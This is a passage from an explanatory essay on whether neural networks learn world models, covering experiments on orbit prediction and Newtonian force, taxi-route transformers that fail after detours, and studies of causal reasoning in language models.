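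### Changes that produce Newton's force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model had failed and made three changes to the training.

The first concerned the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the network had to learn that neighbouring intervals are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published network with *linear probes*, linear regressions that predict some quantity from a network's internal values. The probes recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate accurate distances or forces. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

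This created a second problem. When the network predicted many steps ahead, small errors accumulated, and planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network more robust to its own errors. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted better than networks that used intervals at every training set size.

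These two changes still didn't produce Newton's force. That required a third, which limited the network to the last two positions:

| Quantity recovered by the probe | R² with the last 2 positions | R² with the last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given 100 positions, the network fits an ellipse and continues it, as Kepler would have done. Given only two, it has to use something close to

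next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. The limit to two positions therefore supplies part of the answer, since it tells the network that earlier positions don't matter. Liu and colleagues consider this a much weaker hint than building in the law of gravitation, which is fair. But their task was also simpler than the original one. The sun's gravity was the same in every simulation, so the network never had to infer it.

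The network with the longer history made more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting the network with the lower prediction error would therefore have meant selecting the one with the poorer representation of force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would generalize better to conditions far from its training data. This is plausible, since a force law still applies when the orbit is not an ellipse, but the probes only show that the force is represented inside the network, not that the network could use it in a new task.

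### Taxi routes with detours

An earlier experiment came closer to the theorems because it interfered with the model's actions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and different co-authors trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always produced valid routes between two points, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over others.

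The researchers then occasionally replaced a turn the models had chosen with another legal one. A driver who knew the map would find another route after such a detour, but when only 1% of turns were replaced, the share of valid journeys fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds for a model trained on the shortest routes.

A model trained on random journeys performed much better. The shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so records of them don't show how to recover from one. Random journeys provide examples of recovery, much as randomising an expert's actions improved the models in Ghosh's experiments. The difference between the taxi models is evidence that the variety of actions in the training data matters, even when the network and training objective stay the same.

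### Causal claims in text

Unlike most records, the text that language models learn from contains statements about causes. Richens and Everitt note that these models do well on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagree about how. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević and colleagues (2023) argue that the models repeat causal facts that people have written down. A model trained on many statements that altitude affects temperature can predict what would happen to the temperature if a town moved uphill, without inferring anything from data on altitudes and temperatures.

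This could explain correct answers to familiar questions, and it would also predict failures where the text gives no answer or a wrong one. But a model trained on text may still learn to infer causes. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen et al., 2023) distinguishes passive data from observational data. A language model's training is passive because the model doesn't choose what happens in the text. But the text describes many interventions, such as laboratory experiments and attempts to fix a computer program, so it isn't purely observational, and the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't apply directly to it.

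Lampinen and colleagues also showed that a network can learn to experiment just by imitating an expert. They recorded an expert who intervened on the variables of a small simulated system, observed the results, and then used them to maximise a target variable. A network trained to imitate these recordings could do the same in new systems, including ones with causal links that the training data had left out. It avoided the self-delusion of the two-box example because the recordings contained everything the expert knew about each system.

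The network had learned a strategy for finding causes, not the causes themselves. A language model with such a strategy could still have little information about a particular system until it ran experiments or someone supplied the results.

To distinguish inference from recall, a test needs causal relations that the model can't have read about. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a task from developmental psychology in which some objects, called blickets, switch on a machine. The model has to find out which objects are blickets by placing them on the machine, because the assignment is arbitrary and no text contains the answer.

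Language models did well when any single blicket was enough to start the machine, but systematically worse when it needed several blickets together, even when the evidence for this rule was equally strong. The pattern appeared across model families and sizes, and adults show a similar bias. The bias shrank considerably when a model was asked to list possible rules and then eliminate those the evidence contradicted. This suggests that the models could often come up with the right rule but settled too early on a more familiar one.

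In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) asked people and four language models to judge how likely one variable in a collider was, given the others. A collider is a causal structure in which two causes share an effect, as when rain and a washing truck both wet the street. GPT-4o and Claude came closest to the correct pattern of reasoning. Unlike Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5, they showed *explaining away*, in which learning that it has rained makes the truck a less likely reason for a wet street.

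All four models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o is evidence against the view that language models can't do this kind of reasoning at all. But the task gave the models the causal graph, and they had to reason from it. A model could do this perfectly and still be unable to infer the graph from a table of data or predict what its own actions would change.
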